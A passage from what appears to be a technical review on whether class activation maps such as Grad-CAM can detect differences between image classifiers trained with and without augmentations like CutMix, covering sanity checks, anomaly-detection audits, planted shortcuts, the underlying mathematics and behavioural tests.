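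The object carries no information about the scene, because every object appears equally often in every scene. The map may be misleading, or Mixup may have led the network to use the object anyway. Alternatively, a late-layer cell at the dog's position may contribute evidence about the forest, because it responds to a large area that includes the surrounding bamboo. Removing the object and measuring the scene network's accuracy would show whether the network depends on it. A contrast score for each augmentation would show how common the problem is.

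### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend at all on what a network has learned. They ran two tests in which a map that reflects learning should change. In the first, they replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 steps, working back from the output. In the second, they trained small networks on pictures of digits and clothing with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95 per cent of their training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures.

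They measured similarity with SSIM, Spearman correlation (with and without the signs of the map values), and the Pearson correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the edges in a map.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM passed their tests. Its maps changed when they randomised the model's weights, and became more disconnected when they shuffled the labels. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, however many layers the researchers randomised. But the result for Grad-CAM depends on how similarity is measured. By SSIM, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be partly because regions that are empty in both maps raise SSIM.

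When the integrated gradients maps kept their signs, the Spearman correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The correlation stayed high with absolute values, and the outline of a bird was still visible in the map.

Later work disputes whether a large change in the map after the weights are randomized should count as passing the test. Binder and colleagues objected that a method producing pure noise would do very well. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and suggested that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients. Some of the change in a map could therefore come from this noise rather than from the loss of what the network had learned.

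For augmentation studies, showing that a map method can distinguish a trained network from one with random weights is only a minimum requirement. A network with random weights can't classify anything, whereas a baseline network and a CutMix network both classify well and differ much less from each other than a trained network does from a random one.

### Telling abnormal networks from normal ones

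In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) used more realistic differences and compared them with seed noise. They trained 12 reference ResNet-50s on ImageNet with the same settings but different seeds, and compared them with 24 ResNet-50s whose training was abnormal in some way.

For a given picture, let $z$ be the abnormal network's map and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ the reference networks' maps. The anomaly score is

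$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

The numerator is the abnormal map's average distance from the reference maps, and the denominator is the reference maps' average distance from one another. A score of 1 means the network differs from the others no more than they differ among themselves. The distance $d$ is LPIPS, which compares two images using the internal features of a pretrained network and agrees well with human judgments of similarity.

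They averaged the score over 50 pictures and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than those of all 12 reference networks. An ordinary network would pass this test by chance about one time in 13. The last four columns give the number of networks detected. Caricatures are synthetic images of what a layer responds to in a picture.

| Change in training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Networks | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | Caricatures |
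|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to pictures | 40% or lower | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pictures redrawn in other styles | 60.2% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Small alterations chosen to fool the network | Noticeably lower in most cases | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Backdoor (a hidden trigger that causes errors) | At most 1 point lower | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Class number printed on some or all pictures | Much lower only if on all | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
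| Faces blurred | Less than 1 point lower | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class left out | Almost unchanged | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM detected nine of the ten networks in the first three rows. The one it missed was trained with extremely small alterations, so it may have barely differed from a normal network. Grad-CAM detected only four of the other 14 networks.

Several of these changes closely resemble augmentation. Grad-CAM detected the added noise and the redrawn pictures, which greatly reduced accuracy, but not the blurred faces, which barely affected it. CutMix raises ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by about two percentage points. Accuracy is only a rough guide to how much a network has changed, but these results suggest that Grad-CAM could easily miss the effect of a mild augmentation.

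Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made the test easier than comparing real networks, which differ in more than their seeds, so they regard failures as strong evidence against a method. Grad-CAM's detection rates were the same with two other versions of LPIPS, but a measure designed for maps, such as top-k overlap, or a larger sample of pictures might detect more.

The choice of pictures also matters. Another test compared 40 ordinary pictures with 40 on which the abnormal network should behave differently, such as those containing the backdoor trigger. The measure was the probability that an affected picture has a higher anomaly score than an ordinary one. A probability of 0.5 is chance, and anything from 0.4 to 0.6 is indistinguishable from chance.

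| Abnormal network | Affected pictures | Probability for Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Six backdoors | Pictures with the trigger | 0.95–0.99 |
| Faces blurred | Harmonica pictures with faces | 0.76 |
| Welsh springer spaniels left out | Welsh springer spaniels | 0.81 |
| Backpacks or academic gowns left out | The missing class | 0.59 and 0.58 |
| Class number printed on pictures | Pictures with the number | 0.53–0.55 |

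On randomly chosen pictures, Grad-CAM did not detect the blurred faces, the missing spaniels or three of the backdoors, but it detected all of them on the affected pictures. An average over a whole test set can therefore hide a real difference that affects only some pictures. A study of Cutout, for example, could test pictures of partly hidden objects separately.

### Artefacts that a network has to use

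A planted clue is useful for testing maps only if the network relies on it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), a different group from the inventors of CAMs, object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that Yang and Kim's scene networks could have ignored the dog and used the background alone. The accuracy figures rule this out for the first six networks, which did much worse without the dog, but not for the other four.

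Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by randomly assigning labels to photographs of two similar bird species, so the original content did not predict the label. They then altered every picture with one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network could therefore beat chance only by using the alteration.

Of the 100 ResNet-34s trained this way, 70 reached over 95 per cent accuracy. For those networks, nearly all of a map's total attribution should lie in the region that the alteration affects. None of the five methods tested, including Grad-CAM, consistently came close. The best, SHAP, put 69 per cent there when the region covered 40 per cent of the picture, compared with the 40 per cent expected from a random map.

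Some of Grad-CAM's shortfall may come from its low resolution, since a coarse map can't follow the edges of a small watermark. The maps also located missing watermarks less reliably than present ones. A network can recognise the unaltered class by the watermark's absence, but the maps often failed to highlight the place where it would have been.

Another experiment varied how useful the bird was. They kept each original label with probability $r$ and swapped it otherwise, with $r$ between 0.5 and 1. The Shapley value gives the alteration a fair share of the credit by averaging how much accuracy it adds on its own and how much it adds to the bird. Suppose the network is always right with the alteration, and its accuracy is $a$ with the bird alone and 0.5 with neither. The alteration's share is then

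$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0.5)+(1-a)\big]}{1-0.5} = 1.5 - a$$

Since $a$ can't exceed $r$, the share is at least $1.5 - r$. If $r = 0.8$, at least 70 per cent of the map should fall on the alteration, and this minimum declines as the bird becomes more informative. In 120 networks, SHAP showed a clear decline for watermarks, and input gradients followed the expected range only for watermarked pictures. There was no such trend for the other alterations. This result is more discouraging for augmentation studies than the failures on extreme cases, because augmentation is likely to change how much a network relies on something without making it switch completely.

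*AttributionLab* (2023) gets more certainty by making the whole test synthetic, but acknowledges that its settings may look primitive beside real pictures and networks.

### Shortcuts of different strengths

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, obtained better results from Grad-CAM by averaging over many pictures. They studied shortcuts, which are clues that go with a label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. Their method, OSCAR, compares three networks. For photographs of faces, these were:

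- a test network that learned hair colour from 10,000 pictures in which nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men, with only 25 exceptions of each kind;
- a reference network that learned hair colour from a set more nearly balanced by gender;
- a gender network that learned to predict gender from that same set.

If the test network uses gender as a shortcut, its maps should resemble the gender network's maps in ways that the reference network's maps don't. OSCAR divides each map into blocks, ranks the blocks by average value, and takes each block's median rank over the test pictures. This leaves one list of ranks per network. It then calculates the partial correlation between the test network $T$ and the gender network $G$, which removes what both share with the reference network $R$:

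$$\rho_{TG\cdot R} = \frac{r_{TG} - r_{TR}\,r_{GR}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TR}^2)(1-r_{GR}^2)}}$$

Here each $r$ is an ordinary correlation between two lists. If $r_{TG}$ is 0.8, $r_{TR}$ is 0.5 and $r_{GR}$ is 0.4, the partial correlation is about 0.76.

A repeat of the experiment used chest X-rays and brain scans, where the shortcut was the patient's sex. The ranges cover different ways of dividing the map.

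| Pictures | Label | ResNet-50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Blond hair | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Brain scans | Alzheimer's disease | 0.89 | Not tested |

Achara and colleagues then weakened the shortcut by raising the number of exceptions of each kind from 25 to 2,000. The partial correlation fell from strongly positive to negative for faces and towards zero for X-rays. The test network's accuracy on its worst-performing group rose, which suggests that it was relying less on the shortcut. The ordinary correlation between the test and gender networks changed less, and for X-rays hardly at all. A reference network can therefore reveal a difference that direct comparison does not show.

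They also used the maps to change the network's behaviour. Before the final pooling step, they reduced the influence of locations that OSCAR linked to gender and increased the influence of those linked to hair colour. For ResNet-50 on faces, accuracy for the worst group rose from 20.79 to 74.8 per cent. When they applied the same adjustments to the wrong locations, accuracy averaged 21.14 per cent. This is good evidence that the locations identified in the maps mattered to the prediction. The method helped InceptionV3 less, raising its accuracy from 17.19 to 37.99 per cent, and it made little difference on X-rays.

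The partial correlations for faces were also stable when all three networks were retrained with different seeds, although the maps of individual pictures could still vary a lot.

OSCAR's p-values are probably too small, because the test shuffles the blocks as if they were independent. With blocks 16 pixels wide, all 196 are interpolated from ResNet-50's 49 cells, so their values are correlated.

The method also needs pictures that line up, as cropped faces and chest X-rays roughly do. In CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a dog can appear anywhere in the picture, so the median rank of a block means little. With aligned pictures, one could adapt the method to augmentation by using the baseline as the reference, a CutMix network as the test network, and a third network trained to recognise a suspected clue, such as the background.

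### From planted differences to augmentation

Most of these experiments use much larger differences than an augmentation study is likely to find. The two BAM networks have different classes, so their maps explain different predictions. The researchers also knew which region or clue to look for, whereas CutMix might slightly change a network's use of many features across the whole image.

Planted differences can still show how sensitive a comparison is. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on networks that are certain to use a known feature before analysing the real one. For augmentation, one could add a small class-specific mark to 1, 3, 10 or 30 per cent of the training pictures and train several networks at each level. If the maps reveal the mark only at 30 per cent, finding no difference for CutMix is weak evidence against a small effect. The networks' accuracy on pictures with the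 wrong class's mark would show how much they use the marks.

One could also vary the amount of augmentation in known steps, applying CutMix to none, a quarter, half or all of the training batches, with the same number of weight updates and several seeds at each step. If the maps' difference from the baseline grew steadily with the amount of CutMix, it would be hard to attribute to chance. That would link the change in the maps to CutMix, but it wouldn't show whether the networks had started to use different parts of the picture.

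## What the mathematics of class activation maps allows

Two networks can give the same probabilities for every possible image and still have different class activation maps, and they can also have the same maps but make different predictions. Both facts follow from the formulas for the maps and don't depend on which images the networks are given.

### Adding one vector to every class's weights

Take a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. For each channel $k$, choose a number $v_k$ and add it to the weight that connects the channel to every class. The new logit for class $c$ is

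$$S'_c = \sum_k (w_k^c + v_k)\,F_k = S_c + g, \qquad g = \sum_k v_k F_k$$

The extra term $g$ is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it:

$$P'_c = \frac{e^{S_c+g}}{\sum_d e^{S_d+g}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_d e^{S_d}} = P_c$$

But the class activation map changes at every location where the added features are active:

$$M'_c(i,j) = M_c(i,j) + \sum_k v_k A^k_{ij}$$

Suppose a grid has two locations, the feature maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the weights are (2, 0) for "cat" and (0, 0) for "dog". Each feature map averages 0.5. The table shows the effect of two choices of $v$.

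| | Original | $v$ = (0, 2) | $v$ = (−2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat weights | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Dog weights | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| Cat and dog logits | 1 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Probability of "cat" | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Cat map | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Dog map | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) |

With $v$ = (0, 2), the cat map becomes flat. With $v$ = (−2, 2), its peak moves to the other location, and its Pearson correlation with the original cat map is −1. Grad-CAM has the same problem because, for this kind of network, it is the same map after a ReLU and a change of scale.

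A real network allows much more freedom. ResNet-50 has 2,048 final feature maps of only 49 cells each. If 49 of them are linearly independent for a given picture, a suitable $v$ can turn that picture's cat map into any pattern. But the same $v$ applies to all pictures and classes, so the maps can't be chosen separately. The difference between two classes' maps for a given picture also stays the same whatever $v$ is. In the table, the cat map minus the dog map is (2, 0) in every column.

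Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make a more general version of the argument. Adding any function of the image to all the logits leaves the probabilities and training loss unchanged, but adds that function's gradient to each logit's gradient. They conclude that a single logit's gradient may carry little information about how a network distinguishes the classes, and they list Grad-CAM among the methods that rely on such gradients.

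Srinivas and Fleuret's argument also applies to deletion tests. The shared function can fall by different amounts depending on which patch is deleted, so it can change which patch seems to matter most to a logit. They recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy rather than in the logit. Hesse and colleagues' rank-based deletion score is based on drops in the logit, so it has this weakness even though rescaling does not affect it.

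### Rescaling a channel

Not every change to the weights affects the map. Multiply one feature map by a positive number $a$, and divide that channel's weight for every class by $a$:

$$\frac{w_k^c}{a}\cdot a A^k_{ij} = w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

Each channel's contribution stays the same, and so do the logits and the maps. In the example, doubling the first feature map to (2, 0) and halving the cat weight to 1 still gives the cat map (2, 0).

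ReLU networks allow this kind of exchange throughout. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) describes it for a single unit, where multiplying the incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing the outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's function unchanged. Comparing raw weights or feature maps would therefore show a difference between two networks that compute the same function. Class activation maps avoid this mistake, but not the one caused by a shared vector.

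### The same map with different predictions

A cat map depends on the feature maps and the cat weights, while the probability of "cat" also depends on the logits of every other class. If the dog weights in the original example change from (0, 0) to (4, 0), the dog logit rises from 0 to 2 and the network predicts "dog". The cat map is still (2, 0), so comparing only cat maps would show no difference between the two networks.

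Multiplying all the weights by 10 raises the probability of "cat" from 73 to 99.995 per cent but doesn't change the normalised cat map, because normalisation discards a map's strength.

*Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether saliency maps follow a model's output when X-rays and brain scans change subtly. For a commercial research prototype, the area under the ROC curve fell by 8.6 per cent with no effect on the saliency map. The test altered the images given to one model rather than comparing two models on the same images, so it is only indirect evidence about augmentation. It does show that a model's performance can fall substantially while its map stays the same.

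They also tested seven attribution methods on networks they had trained themselves, using a score called prediction–saliency correlation. On chest X-rays, the highest score for sensitivity was 0.25 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38). The Radiological Society of North America's summary, *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2023), lists Grad-CAM among the seven.

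### What weight decay does to the shared vector

The shared vector would matter less if training kept it small. For one training picture, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights of class $c$ is $(P_c - y_c)F$, where $y_c$ is that class's share of the label. Adding this up over the classes gives

$$\sum_c (P_c - y_c)\,F = (1-1)\,F = 0$$

because the probabilities and the label shares each sum to 1. Ordinary gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the class weights. This includes training with Mixup and CutMix, whose blended labels also sum to 1.

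Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, does change the average. Kunin and colleagues derive that the sum of the class weights decays exponentially:

$$\sum_c w_k^c(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\sum_c w_k^c(0)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the decay strength and $t$ is the learning rate times the number of updates. They trained VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and the sums in its last layer followed the predicted curves almost perfectly.

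Their training ran for about 39,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.1, so $t$ is about 3,900. A weight decay of 0.0001 would leave 68 per cent of the initial sum. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, speeds up the decay about tenfold at the common setting of 0.9, which would leave only 2 per cent. So weight decay can nearly eliminate the shared vector, but it may not do so in a short or weakly regularised training run.

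The number of classes matters too. If the initial weights are independent random numbers, their average over $C$ classes is typically $\sqrt{C}$ times smaller than a single weight, which is about 32 times smaller for ImageNet but only about 3 times smaller for CIFAR-10.

This reassurance doesn't extend to Adam, a popular training algorithm that gives each weight its own step size. Its updates generally don't sum to zero over the classes, even though the gradients still do. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) shows that this shifts the average output vector in language models, and *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) links the same shift to growing logits. The effect arises partly because some words are much more common than others. It may be weaker in image collections with equal numbers of pictures per class, but it is worth checking for when comparing networks trained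 with Adam.

### Subtracting the average class

A simple repair removes the shared vector completely, however the network was trained. Subtract the average map over all $C$ classes:

$$\tilde{M}_c(i,j) = M_c(i,j) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_d M_d(i,j)$$

Adding $v$ changes both terms by the same amount, so $v$ cancels. In the example, the original average map is (1, 0), and subtracting it from the cat map leaves (1, 0). With $v$ = (0, 2), the average is (1, 2), and (2, 2) minus (1, 2) is again (1, 0).

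Subtracting the average weight vector before making the map has the same effect. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) proves that this subtraction leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged in a linear output layer without a bias. *COSMO* (2026) states that only one of the sets of logits that give the same probabilities has an average of zero, so the subtraction leaves no choice of constant to add to the logits.

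For Grad-CAM in any network, the equivalent is to compute the map for the class's logit minus the average logit. The subtraction has to come before the ReLU, because the ReLU discards negative values that belong in the average.

The repaired map has a slightly different meaning. It shows which locations favour "cat" over the average class, so it depends on the list of classes. ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds, which all contribute to the average, so evidence common to all dogs counts for less. Subtracting the map of one rival class also cancels the shared vector, and the result may be easier to interpret when two models disagree about a particular pair such as "cat" and "dog".

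The repair also doesn't make the map unique. Global average pooling doesn't depend on the order of the cells, so rearranging the cells of all the feature maps in the same way leaves every logit unchanged. For example, mirroring a network's final feature maps from left to right just before pooling would mirror its class activation maps without changing its output for any picture. Standard convolutional layers can't do exactly this, but they can move information sideways by a cell or more. A cell's position therefore doesn't guarantee which pixels it depends on.

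### HiResCAM and the averaging of gradients

Grad-CAM has a separate problem in networks that don't end in pooling. Such a network can give each location its own weight, and Grad-CAM averages these weights over the grid. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that the averaged map can highlight locations that contribute nothing to the logit. Their alternative multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

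$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

Suppose a network has one channel with the feature map (1, 3), and its logit is a weighted sum of the two cells. The table compares two sets of weights.

| | Weights (2, 0) | Weights (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| HiResCAM | (2, 0) | (0, 6) |

The average gradient is 1 for both networks, so their Grad-CAM maps are identical even though each network uses a different location. For the first network, Grad-CAM is highest on the cell with a weight of zero. The HiResCAM values add up to the logit. Draelos and Carin prove that this holds, apart from any bias, for every network that ends in a single fully connected layer.

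The experiments measured this difference on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with marked objects, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 with the pooling removed. The average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the locations the model used ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero, which follows from the proof and is not an experimental finding.

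People who compared the maps found that Grad-CAM's looked larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped the marked objects slightly better, with an average intersection over union of 31.8 per cent in the ResNet, against 29.1 per cent for HiResCAM. A score based on marked objects can therefore favour Grad-CAM, even though it is the less faithful method.

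Switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM would make little difference in many augmentation studies. In networks with global average pooling and one linear layer, such as standard ResNets and DenseNets, the two methods give the same map at the last convolutional layer, apart from the ReLU. In networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as the original VGG, neither method is guaranteed to highlight only the regions the model used.

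### Maps that highlight what a network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the problem on networks that can't use part of the picture. They begin with a small untrained network that has one convolutional layer, a pooling layer and a linear layer with no weights for the lower half of the grid. If the other weights are random with variance $\tau^2$ and there are $V > 20$ filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any location satisfies

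$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m \rVert_2$$

where $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the grid sizes before and after pooling, and $m$ is the patch of the picture at that location. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, including the half that the network ignores.

With random weights, the sum inside Grad-CAM is equally likely to be positive or negative at each location. The ReLU removes the negative values, so the average of the rest is above zero. We can infer little from this about a trained network, because its weights are no longer random.

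Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained a network similar to VGG-16 on ImageNet after permanently removing the connections from the bottom 9 of its 14 rows of final cells. As a result, nothing in the bottom 24 per cent of the picture could affect the output. The network still classified 66.5 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent for an unrestricted version.

They then made two sets of 100 pictures, one by joining pieces of photographs and the other with an image generator. Each picture shows two animals of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the invisible part. They measured the length of the map's vector within the invisible part as a percentage of its length over the whole picture.

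| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

A flat map would score about 49, so Grad-CAM does favour the visible part. But Grad-CAM's score should be zero, and a viewer could easily conclude that the network had used the lower animal.

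HiResCAM got a perfect score, but its maps were blank over the bottom 61 per cent of each picture, even though the network received input from more than half of that area through cells higher up. Each final cell draws on a wide region of the picture, so the network may have used pixels in areas that a HiResCAM map leaves blank.

This failure cannot occur in the same form in a ResNet, because pooling gives every cell of a channel the same weight, so the lower rows cannot be disconnected on their own. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave extending their theory to such networks for future work. The result matters more for comparing training regimes on VGG-style networks, where an augmentation could change which locations the later layers use without changing the Grad-CAM map.

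### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a broader negative result. It applies to attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output for the picture minus its average output over some baseline inputs, such as a black image.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

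SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorems also assume that the feature can vary around its current value, that some baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the set of possible models includes ones that behave in any chosen way near the picture and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLUs easily meet the last condition.

Under these assumptions, a model can combine any local behaviour with any attribution value. Suppose a model $f$ has one input feature, with a current value of 1 and a baseline value of 0. Completeness then makes the attribution $f(1) - f(0)$. If $f(z) = 3z$, the attribution is 3 and the function is steep at 1. If $f$ instead rises from 0 to 3 and levels off before $z = 1$, the attribution is still 3, but a small change to the feature has no effect on the output. If $f$ equals 3 everywhere, it behaves the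 same way near 1, but the attribution is 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence as a limit on any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two behaviours:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin does equally well. Both quantities are worst cases over all models in the set, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee. It doesn't imply that attributions are uninformative for all or even most networks.

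The theorems don't directly apply to Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM has no baseline, its values don't add up to the output after the ReLU and normalisation, and Bilodeau and colleagues don't discuss it. The signed class activation map satisfies a form of completeness if the final cells count as the inputs, since its average is the logit without the bias. But a pooled network is linear from those cells onwards, so the assumption of a rich set of models fails. Neither the theorems nor the formula for the map settles the harder question of how the cells depend on the pixels.

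They also tested whether trained networks are better behaved than the theory requires. They trained ten networks on each of three image collections, including CIFAR-10, and used attributions to predict how the output would respond to changes in a single pixel. SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple model around each picture) were all close to random guessing. This counts against pixel-level explanations, but it may not apply to coarse maps, because one pixel is a much finer target than a dog's head.

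*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which concerns agreement between models, gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. Its examples are mainly decision trees and linear models, but retrained image classifiers show a similar tension. If one network relies on a dog's ears and another on its muzzle, faithful maps of the two have to differ.

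### Possible divergence and typical divergence

One reply to all these counterexamples is that training favors some of the networks the mathematics allows over others. Nobody adds a large $v$ to a CutMix model's weights, and weight decay discourages a large $v$. Researchers have trained networks to produce different maps while keeping their predictions, but training in an ordinary augmentation study doesn't reward this.

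Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of ordinary networks have so much visible structure if gradients can be arbitrary. They suggest that a network's logits also come to reflect what pictures of each class usually look like, although the training loss doesn't require it. In their experiments, strengthening this link made the gradients more structured and more useful as explanations, and weakening it made them less so. This helps explain why maps often look sensible, but it also means that two networks' gradients could differ because the networks have learned different things about typical pictures, even if they tell the classes apart in the same way.

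The reply is strongest against the shared vector, because its size is easy to measure. One can compare the length of the average weight vector with the typical length of a class's weights after subtracting that average, without any images. One can also repeat the whole comparison with repaired maps. If CutMix and baseline maps differ by the same amount before and after the repair, the shared vector isn't responsible for the difference.

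It is weaker against differences that arise from ordinary training. Retrained copies of a network can have almost the same accuracy but clearly different maps. Networks with equal accuracy need not assign equal probabilities to every picture, so these copies may behave differently on some inputs. Changing the inputs and recording the networks' predictions can show whether they do, which the maps alone can't.

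## Behavioural tests of what augmentation changed

A faithful class activation map shows where the evidence for a class is, but not what that evidence is. One network may recognise a cardinal by its red feathers and another by the shape of its crest, and both maps will highlight the bird.

Suppose the final grid has two cells, with the bird in the second. Both networks have one channel for redness and one for crest shape, and each channel has the values (0, 4). The first network gives "cardinal" the weights (1, 0) and the second gives it (0, 1), so both produce the map (0, 4) and a logit of 2. Turning the bird grey reduces the redness channel to (0, 0), so the first network's logit falls to 0 while the second's stays at 2. New maps of the grey picture would also differ, but making them requires already having thought to change the colour.

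### Finding a difference without guessing it first

Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, look for such cues by asking which training pictures each prediction depends on. Their method has five steps:

1. Train many networks under each regime, each on a random subset of the training pictures.
2. For each test picture, fit a linear formula that predicts the network's output from which training pictures were in the subset. The formula has one weight per training picture, and the list of weights is called a datamodel.
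3. Scale each datamodel to length 1, then subtract the part of the first regime's datamodel that points in the same direction as the second's.
4. Use principal component analysis to find the main patterns in what remains, and collect the test pictures that fit each pattern best.
5. Look at those pictures, guess what they have in common, add that feature to other pictures and measure how both sets of networks respond.

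For example, suppose only two training pictures matter for a test picture of a spider, one of a spider on a leaf and one of a spider in a web. If the datamodels are (0.6, 0.8) with augmentation and (1, 0) without, the subtraction leaves (0, 0.8), which points to the picture with the web.

Shah and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks trained with and without random crops and horizontal flips on LIVING17, a set of animal pictures from ImageNet. Average accuracy was 89 per cent with augmentation and 81 per cent without. One group of test pictures showed spiders in webs, and another showed salamanders with yellow and black spots. The last step confirmed both suspicions:

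| Pattern laid over the picture at 30% opacity | Class | Rise in confidence, with augmentation | Rise in confidence, without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web | Spider | 11 points | 1 point |
| Yellow polka dots | Salamander | 14 points | 2 points |

The paper's introduction gives 15 points for the web and a figure caption gives 13, instead of 11, but the contrast is large with all three numbers. So ordinary augmentation raised accuracy and also made the networks rely more on webs and spots. Shah and colleagues found similar patterns when they used only test pictures on which the two regimes' predictions agreed, so the method can detect differences that don't show up in predictions on unaltered pictures.

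The effect sizes compare each altered picture with the original. A control, such as the web's lines in scrambled positions, would make them more convincing, because augmented networks might respond more to any fine pattern. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs enough networks to estimate a weight for every training picture, although a tenth of the original number of networks gave similar results.

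### Watermarks and backgrounds

Maps can also suggest what to test. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, and that a ResNet-50's saliency maps for "carton" highlighted it. They then added a similar watermark to every validation picture. The table shows how this affected ResNet-50s trained in different ways. AugMix blends several altered copies of the same picture, and style transfer repaints pictures in the style of paintings.

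| Training | Accuracy lost, all classes (points) | Rise in average probability of "carton" (points) | Rise in accuracy on cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 26.7 | 7.56 | 40 |
| Mixup | 18.6 | 3.43 | 38 |
| CutMix | 14.8 | 1.92 | 22 |
| Cutout | 18.0 | 2.93 | 32 |
| AugMix | 16.8 | 2.61 | 36 |
| Style transfer | 17.3 | 4.91 | 52 |

The first column of results is hard to interpret because a watermark also obscures the object, and some of these networks are more robust to occlusion. The probability of "carton" is a more specific measure, since obscuring a goldfish shouldn't make it look like a carton. By that measure, every augmentation reduced reliance on the watermark, and CutMix reduced it most. Label mixing makes networks less confident, which could lower the figures for Mixup and CutMix, but Cutout doesn't change the labels and still reduced the rise in that probability by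 more than half.

The last column uses only 50 pictures, and the gap between plain training and Mixup is just one carton picture. Style transfer did worse than plain training in that column, which Li, Evtimov and colleagues cite as a case where reducing reliance on one cue (texture) increases reliance on another. The other two columns show the opposite. The table has only one network per training regime, so the smaller gaps could be due to random seeds.

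Testing reliance on backgrounds needs a more careful control. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "insect", and pasted them onto other backgrounds. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 96.2 per cent of the original pictures, 82.3 per cent of those with a background from another picture of the same class, and 76.3 per cent of those with a background from a random class. The 6.0-point difference between the last two figures measures reliance on the background's class. The 19.9-point drop from the original pictures to the random backgrounds would overstate it, because most of that drop occurs even when the background's class stays the same, and probably reflects damage from cutting and pasting.

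Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, which is a form of augmentation. On pictures with random backgrounds, it was 17.3 points more accurate than a network trained on the original pictures. On backgrounds alone, it was only 15 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 11 per cent. Its saliency maps highlighted more of the object, which is consistent with its behaviour, but the maps cover only two example pictures, and the augmentation was designed to make the background useless.

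### Grad-CAM and noise tests on the same networks

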